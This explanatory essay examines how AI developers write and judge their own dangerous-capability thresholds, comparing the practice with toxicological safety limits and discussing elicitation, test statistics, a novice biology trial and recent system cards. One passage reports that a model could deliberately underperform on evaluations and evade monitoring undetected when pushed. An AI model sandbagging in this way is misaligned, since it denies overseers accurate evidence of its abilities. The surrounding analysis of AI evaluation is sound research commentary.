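# AI Safety Thresholds Set from Developers' Own Tests, and the Conflict of Interest

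## What a capability threshold is and who decides that it has been crossed

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer says it should apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Such abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. The companies that build the most advanced models write these thresholds themselves, run most of the tests, and judge whether a model has crossed one. These companies depend on selling the models, and their own test results affect whether, when and in what form they may do so.

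On 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had become the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

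Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that Astra's training data had included some of those flaws, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In later tests run by experts, Astra broke through the defenses of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

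OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. In the same announcement, it judged that those protections now reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. ChatGPT's paying subscribers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced hacking abilities went to a small group of testers first.

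OpenAI's finding that its own product, Astra, had crossed the limit delayed the company and restricted what it could offer. It could still sell the product because it also found that its safeguards were good enough. An outsider has more reason to believe the first finding, because it was bad for OpenAI's business, but both rested on OpenAI's judgement against standards it had written. The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, praised the company for disclosing unusually well, including facts against its own interest, but objected that the threshold, the scale and the assessment were all OpenAI's own.

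### Frameworks, tests and safeguards

A developer publishes its thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that also describes its tests and its planned responses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

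All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on release, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine contain capability thresholds (Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's do not), nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing. Anthropic and Google have both rewritten their frameworks since METR's count, and California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

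The tests are called evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, defines an evaluation as a structured test of a model's capabilities in a given domain. Developers also use evaluations to find out what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Some of the most expensive are trials in which novices work through a simulated series of weapon-making steps, one group with the model's help and another without it, so that testers can measure the difference.

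A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, can include giving the model tools, wording the prompts well, training it for the task, or letting it try repeatedly. In the update log to its framework, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation. Staff had not always let the model reason in writing before answering, or taken the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities to be low.

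Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run software that screens what users ask and what models answer, monitor what models do, limit who gets access, and protect the weights from theft. A deployment threshold is a condition a model must meet before its developer releases it or uses it internally. It usually concerns the danger that remains with safeguards in place. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires such safeguards during development. Astra had crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI then judged that it met a deployment threshold.

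A finding that a model has crossed no threshold matters at least as much as a finding that it has crossed one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as acceptable for further development and deployment, on the reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. An evaluation that misses an ability may therefore fail to trigger further safeguards.

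Most outsiders learn of the results from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the models the company has on release at the time, and some that only staff use, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks.

### Five steps, and who takes them

The phrase "the company tests its own model" combines five jobs that different people could do: choosing which dangers to write limits for, writing the limits, running the tests, judging the results, and deciding what to do next, including whether to change the limit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, shows how one company divides these jobs.

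Anthropic's thresholds cover four dangers: help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with developing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research. None is specifically for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking skills would cross a threshold at OpenAI, but those skills alone would not cross any of Anthropic's. Careful testing cannot make up for leaving a danger off the list, though Anthropic treats the four as a minimum and can examine other dangers in its risk reports.

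The wording of a threshold can leave much open to interpretation. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe and then use it. Anthropic gives no score at which help becomes significant, and it writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company can now use its best current test, but outsiders no longer have a fixed standard to hold it to.

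Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report, with outside parties running some of the evaluations "as appropriate". Colleagues then criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and this feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission, receive the report and the decision only afterwards.

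The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a marginal risk argument. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted risk report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. The policy requires outside review of a risk report's substance only in limited circumstances.

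The decision depends more on those two officers' judgement when the evidence is unclear, and the evidence has become less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

What happens after a threshold is crossed is also partly undecided. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do on its own and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the thresholds, and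 the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It reworded one threshold in May 2026 and another in July.

So the same two people approve the verdict on a model, decide how to respond to it, and propose any change to the limit. The board must approve a change to the limit but, outside the marginal risk exception, not the verdict or the response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from version 3.0 that a policy this flexible, which the company can rewrite at any time, rests on trust. That seems right as a description of where the power lies, although the publication rules make a rewrite visible.

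OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, but senior management makes the final decision, AiNews reported when the current version came out in 2025. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

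Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. It says "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not identify that function. Google (2026) has separately named an internal Launch Review forum that approves model releases. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin.

### Conflict of interest

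Medical and research ethics usually describe the position these companies are in by distinguishing primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose that a judgement ought to serve. For a doctor running a drug trial, that is the patients' health and the truth of the findings. Secondary interests are whatever else the doctor stands to gain or lose, such as fees, shares in the drug's maker or a reputation. Most of them are legitimate. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could sway a judgement that ought to serve the primary one, whether or not it does. A doctor with shares in the drug's maker therefore has a conflict before she records any results, and she still has one if all her results are correct.

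When a developer's staff evaluate a model, the primary interest is a correct answer about what the model can do and how dangerous it is. The secondary interests include revenue, the launch date and the company's standing against its rivals. The definition of a conflict of interest depends on circumstances rather than motives, so it also covers staff who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and saying that a developer has such a conflict accuses nobody of wrongdoing.

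Developers already accept this reasoning in some cases. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to separate the teams that assess models from the teams that develop them, to increase objectivity. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as an outside reviewer of its risk reports, without suggesting that such a person would lie. The employees who draft those reports and the two officers who approve them are paid by Anthropic, so they could not meet this requirement.

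### Accuracy, placement and belief

A conflict of interest can affect whether the test is accurate, whether the threshold is set at the right level, and whether outsiders have reason to trust the test or the threshold, so it helps to consider these questions separately.

A test result is accurate if it matches what the model can really do. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could have overstated its skill if the model had seen the answers in training, while weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A newer source of error is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that Astra could do this in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had instructed the model to behave this way, so the finding does not show that Astra held back in its real tests, but it does mean that a low score from such a model needs other evidence to support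 it.

An accurate test is of little use if the threshold is in the wrong place. OpenAI put its Critical level at a model that can attack many hardened systems unaided. A model that merely halved the work of a skilled human attacker might fall short of that and still do a great deal of damage. Where the threshold belongs depends on who might misuse the model, how good the defences are and how much risk people will accept, none of which can be determined from a benchmark score. Google DeepMind tries to identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. That gives the threshold a rationale, but the company still decides which paths to consider and how much harm counts as severe.

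Outsiders can lack good grounds for accepting a finding even when it is correct. Others could check parts of the Astra evidence. OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who could check whether the flaws were real. The evidence for the safeguards was harder to check. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers also attacked the safeguards, but readers of the announcement had to take OpenAI's word for the 91.5% figure and for the judgement that it was high enough for release.

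## What a test result can say about where a limit belongs

Whether a 91.5% refusal rate was high enough to release Astra depends on how much harm people will accept and how much room they want to leave for error. Toxicologists have built those two choices into a written method for setting limits on chemicals. Comparing that method with AI testing shows what a developer would need to calculate a capability threshold from a test score.

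### From a harmless dose to a limit

For most kinds of harm other than cancer, toxicologists assume that the body can tolerate a chemical up to some dose. For example, many cells in an organ do the same job, so a poison may have to destroy many of them before anything goes wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency's background paper *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains how to get from that assumption to a number.

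Experimenters give groups of animals different daily doses, give one group none, and look for harm. They take the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose and find the highest dose at which it did not appear, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level. They then divide that dose by uncertainty factors. The usual ones are 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. A short study adds a further factor of 10, and so does a study in which even the lowest dose did harm. In the ordinary case the sum is:

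acceptable daily intake = highest dose without observed harm ÷ (10 × 10)

Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2025) assessed the sweetener neotame for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in *Re-evaluation of neotame (E 961) as food additive*. They found no harm in rats that ate 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the highest dose in studies lasting one and two years. They divided that dose by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake of 10 milligrams per kilogram, or 600 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

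The factor of 100 did not come from the rat tests. EPA acknowledges that the original choice of factors appears to have been "rather arbitrary", although later analysis lent it some support. EPA treats the resulting figure as a rough estimate that could be off by a factor of ten or so, and warns against assuming that every dose below it is safe and every dose above it is dangerous.

Even the harmless dose depends partly on judgement. Until 2025, EFSA's limit for neotame was 2 milligrams per kilogram, based on a year-long study in which 200 milligrams per kilogram counted as harmless but dogs on the highest dose had raised levels of a liver enzyme. EFSA asked for new toxicity data before its review and received none. In the review, Castle and colleagues decided that the raised enzyme was not a sign of harm without other liver problems, so they set the dog result aside and the limit rose fivefold.

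The American figure is far lower. *Food Additives Permitted for Direct Addition to Food for Human Consumption; Neotame* (2002), the rule by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the sweetener, puts the acceptable intake at 18 milligrams per person per day, or 0.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Monsanto, the applicant, had submitted 113 studies. In some of them, rats given neotame gained less weight than other rats. Monsanto argued that the rats disliked the taste and ate less, and the European panel accepted this explanation. FDA calculated that the rats had not eaten little enough to explain the difference, so it treated the reduced weight gain as an effect of neotame and based its limit on a dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram instead of 1,000.

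Both agencies divided by 100 and appear to have used the same rat studies, yet their limits differ about 33-fold. The difference would hardly affect consumers, since FDA estimated that even heavy users would take in only about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. But the case shows how much a limit can depend on deciding what counts as harm, even with good data and an agreed margin.

EPA separates the scientists' estimate from the choice of a legal limit. A "risk manager" chooses the limit, considering costs, benefits, feasibility and legal requirements along with the estimate. The same chemical can therefore have one reference dose and several legal limits. At Anthropic, by contrast, the same two officers approve the assessment and decide what to do about it.

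### What AI testing lacks

AI testing has no equivalent of a dose. A milligram is the same in every laboratory, and an experimenter who sees harm at 25 milligrams can go back and try 5. A model that scores 80% on a biology quiz is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 40%, and both scores would fall if the testers wrote harder questions. Testers also can't reduce a model's ability in small steps to find where the danger begins. They can compare it with older or smaller models, but those differ from it in many ways at once.

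Testers also don't know how scores relate to harm. Toxicologists can watch a rat become ill, but nobody can ethically let people try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so developers use proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a proxy score guarantees little. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set. But real attackers choose their own tasks, and the model may do much better or worse on those.

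The gap between a test and the harm people fear is narrower for hacking than for biology. When Astra found and used two unknown flaws in real browser software, the test was close to a real attack. A biology quiz is much further from a working weapon, because it doesn't test for the manual skill, equipment and luck that a weapon-maker would also need.

Finally, AI developers have no agreed safety margin like the factor of 100 that toxicologists use. Anthropic's first framework had a sixfold safety buffer, but the company later abandoned it. Even if developers agreed on a factor of ten, they would have no suitable measurement to divide by it, because a tenth of a quiz score doesn't correspond to a tenth of the danger.

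Developers therefore tend to describe an unacceptable ability in words first, then look for tests that might reveal it. That is reasonable when no scale exists, but it means the margin is set by words such as "significantly", and outsiders can't easily see how large it is.

### Why failing a test proves so little

A rule-out test is a task that a model should be able to do if it has a given dangerous ability, so testers treat failure as evidence that it lacks that ability. For instance, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses probably can't guide a novice through growing one. Such tests are often cheap, and if a model clearly fails them, testers may not need to run the expensive ones.

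Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test leaves little doubt that it can do so, unless it had seen the answer in training. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the test may have missed it because elicitation was weak or the model deliberately underperformed.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, depended on the tools it was given. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer with a limit at 50% would have cleared the model using the first set of tools but flagged it using the second.

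They conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, but they allow that testers may not need one to assess misuse by people. The testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Developers have advantages in this because they can take a version without safety training and train it specifically for the dangerous task, while the public gets a monitored version. Those advantages help more against an amateur than against a government, and most of them disappear if someone steals the weights. Those advantages also don't help much with a model that might act on its own, because it could use abilities that no tester had found.

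Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list other conditions that must hold before a model's failure on a test is reassuring. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, and the proxy task must be necessary for causing the real harm. If the harm can be caused without doing that task, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

Even with a perfect task and perfect tools, a test result depends partly on chance. Suppose a model fails all 10 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 10 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time could therefore fail all 10 attempts, and at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only success rates above about 26%.

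The true rate may be zero. But suppose it is 10%. The ten-attempt test would then show no successes about 35% of the time, and someone with 20 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Longer runs of failures bring the bound down slowly:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate not excluded (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
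|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Ten failed attempts in a test are less reassuring for hacking than for producing a biological agent. A hacker can often repeat an attack many times and see at once whether it worked, while someone trying to produce a biological agent may need weeks for each attempt and may not be able to tell whether it succeeded. Running more attempts in the test reduces only the error that comes from chance, so even three hundred failures with bad tools would reveal little about how the same model would perform with good ones.

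Toxicologists have a similar problem, since a small study is more likely to miss harm at low doses and can make a chemical look safer than it is. EPA lets its scientists adjust for this. In a made-up example, it reduces the total divisor from 1,000 to 800 because the study has 250 animals in each dose group. AI testing has no agreed adjustment of this kind.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a model counts as above or below a threshold depends on the burden of proof. If the model is presumed to be below the threshold until tests show otherwise, a weak test helps the developer release it. If it is presumed to be above, a weak test leads to stronger safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

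Chemical regulators often set a lower limit when evidence is missing. In EPA's example, rats tolerate 5 milligrams per kilogram but not 25, and the reference dose comes to about 0.006. If the experiment had found only the harmful dose, scientists would have to start from 25 and divide by a further 10, which would halve the reference dose to about 0.003. The agency describes extra factors for incomplete data partly as an incentive for others to produce the missing studies.

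The default matters just as much for AI. Google DeepMind clears models that reach none of its listed levels, so a model's clearance can depend on whether an inconclusive test counts as reaching one.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, that outside experts review the answers, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. But they also argue that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so the rule as written could halt a great deal of work on harmless models. People who think a single missed danger could be catastrophic may accept that, while those who expect large benefits from the models, or expect less careful rivals to carry on regardless, may not. More testing would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether stopping harmless work is worse than missing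 a danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence on biological risk. Its models had learned enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But the results didn't support a strong argument that the risk was high either, because passing a biology quiz doesn't show that a model can help a novice make a weapon. The quick tests worked as rule-out tests only while models failed them.

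Anthropic says that in such cases it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It had first activated them in May 2025 and found that it could do so at a reasonable cost. But the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, because evidence that justifies a company's own precautions may not persuade a competitor to adopt them.

The company also warned that safeguards for more capable models might cost much more, or be impossible for one developer to put in place alone. This makes its biology decision an easy test of the precautionary rule. A developer can readily assume danger when in doubt if that means adding a filter, but doing so would be much harder if it meant withholding its best product.

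### A trial with 153 novices

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to watch novices work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to use from a list that included irrelevant ones.

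The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

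Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, against 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. AI users also got further overall, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight because they planned it after seeing how few people had finished.

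The trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

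The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of general training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But people who used the models more heavily were not clearly better at growing cells, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

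The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, partly funded the study, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with its design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, though two of them had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and wrote their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group, which makes it harder for anyone, including a funder, to steer the result. They lowered the standard for successful virus production after the trial had ended, but before they could see which group would benefit.

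The results apply to the models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only a few days before it ended. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6, and Astra followed in September. The older models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so a model that made fewer such mistakes might help much more. Anthropic complained that laboratory studies in general take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

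Even for the models it tested, the trial can't settle whether they had crossed a threshold like Anthropic's, which depends on whether a model gives significant help. The trial is fairly good evidence that those models fell short, at least for users like these, if significant help means a tenfold increase in a novice's chances, but it leaves the question open if doubling them is enough.

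## How a developer's stake can bias its tests, and what defenders answer

Someone has to decide whether doubling a novice's chances counts as significant help, and at Anthropic the people who decide work for the company that sells the model. The argument that this arrangement leads to wrong answers has four premises:

1. The developer gains more from one answer than from the other.
2. Testing a model involves many choices that a competent tester could defend either way.
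3. People who make such choices with a stake in the result drift towards the answer they want, without lying.
4. Outsiders see too little of the testing to correct for the drift.

If all four are true, developers will find their models below the threshold more often than they should, and outsiders won't know which of those findings are wrong.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) go further in *The Watchtower Imperative*, arguing that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". Only one of their three reasons concerns the developer's stake. They argue that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. Their other two reasons are that testers, mostly adult technical professionals, overlook dangers to children and old people, and that tests before release miss harms that build up over months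 of use. An independent laboratory with similar staff, also testing before release, would have the same two problems.

### What a developer gains from a low score

A developer saves time and money if it finds that its model is below a threshold. Before Astra's release, OpenAI paused a large training run after adding new safety and security requirements, and restarted it only on 28 August 2026. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the model. Staff also had to stop any work with Astra that didn't meet the new safeguards.

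One objection is that developers also gain from high scores, because customers and investors pay for capable models. A company that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising how well the model understands software.

Developers have gone to some trouble to get high scores elsewhere. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies test versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a rival developer. The team could not see the private scores, so it did not show how Meta chose among its versions. But a company has little reason to enter so many versions unless it wants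 a high rank.

Both incentives can apply to the same model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design. In the card's assessment of weapons risk, the company reports that the model rarely has new ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Both statements can be true, because designing a protein to order is a narrower task than planning a research programme. But a high score on the benchmarks attracts customers, while a high score in the weapons assessment can lead to restrictions. The two incentives don't cancel out, because a developer could overstate its model's general ability while understating its dangerous abilities.

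Whether a developer wants to avoid crossing a threshold also depends on the consequences of crossing it. OpenAI chose to treat gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, as "High" in biology and chemistry. That decision, OpenAI's verdict on Astra, and Anthropic's 2025 biological precautions are evidence that developers don't always reach the conclusion that suits them, but none of the three kept a product off the market.

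A developer can also reduce its stake in a test's result by adding safeguards whatever the result. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It still restricted the model's help with risky biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models, so less depended on whether that judgment was right.

### The choices in a test

A tester chooses the task, the amount of elicitation, the people to compare the model with, the pass mark and what to publish. In 2025, each of these choices could change a reader's conclusions.

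Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. One of their cases concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI asked its models to pick the one right answer from a list, and o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later asked both models to pick out every right answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format had hidden an improvement, but the choice was defensible because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one.

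Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

How testers elicit a model's abilities could affect its score more than a new generation of models does. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier reached 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72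 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow for several attempts.

Critics who collected cases of weak elicitation in 2025 complained even more about how the companies interpreted their results. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts, but OpenAI did not explain why this left the model below the threshold or what score would have put it above. Anthropic had written that LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, could no longer rule out danger because Sonnet 3.7 did too well on it. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported that results on the same tests fell below its threshold and did not repeat the warning. The critics acknowledged that they had chosen their examples of weak elicitation selectively. The companies published too little for anyone to do a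 systematic count.

Reed and colleagues scored what the companies disclosed about their chemical and biological benchmarks, using STREAM, a reporting checklist that experts from government, companies and outside groups helped develop. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part for at least one test. No report met any of the other seven. Detail varied even within a report. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but 8 of 22 for another. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Two of the analysts usually scored each test separately, and the team invited the companies to dispute the scores, but it acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of the scores.

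Many of these omissions have innocent explanations. Publishing an example question could help someone build a weapon, or the question could leak into a later model's training data, and elicitation methods can be trade secrets. Testers also can't bend a choice towards a desired result if they make it before seeing any results, so what matters is how much a developer fixes in advance.

### Two system cards from September 2026

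Anthropic and OpenAI now publish more of this. For the most advanced biological dangers, both state the marks that would count as a notable or worrying score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives marks for four tests at the Critical level, and Anthropic gives marks for two tests related to novel weapons:

| Developer and test | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: model and design RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above |
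| Anthropic: predict which altered virus shells will assemble | Score of a simple method using a public protein model | Above |
| OpenAI: predict how well altered virus shells will package | 0.600 | 0.528, below |
| OpenAI: predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40, below |
| OpenAI: predict which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45, below |
| OpenAI: predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58, not reached |

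Both virus-shell tests came from Dyno Therapeutics and concern a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic set its mark at the level of a simple method based on a public protein model. OpenAI set its mark at 0.600, although it reports that a simple method using the same public model scores 0.288 on its version of the test. Astra therefore scored far above the simple method but below OpenAI's mark. The two versions gave models different data and used different scoring, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the two marks do show how differently competent teams can set thresholds for similar skills.

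OpenAI says setting the marks for three of these tests was difficult. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the marks as it learns more. It also ran the tests on a version of Astra trained not to refuse. For the protein test, it says its table gives the higher of the two scores, which is the cautious choice because a higher score makes a model look more dangerous.

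Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's marks on both of its tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, because they measure short, well-defined tasks, while the threshold is about replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists. So Anthropic relied heavily on experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated it from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

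In another exercise, five teams that paired biologists with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those two scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the other three teams had largely made up for their lack of expertise. It based its verdict on weaknesses that reviewers found across the exercises, such as unoriginal ideas, poor strategic judgement and invented estimates.

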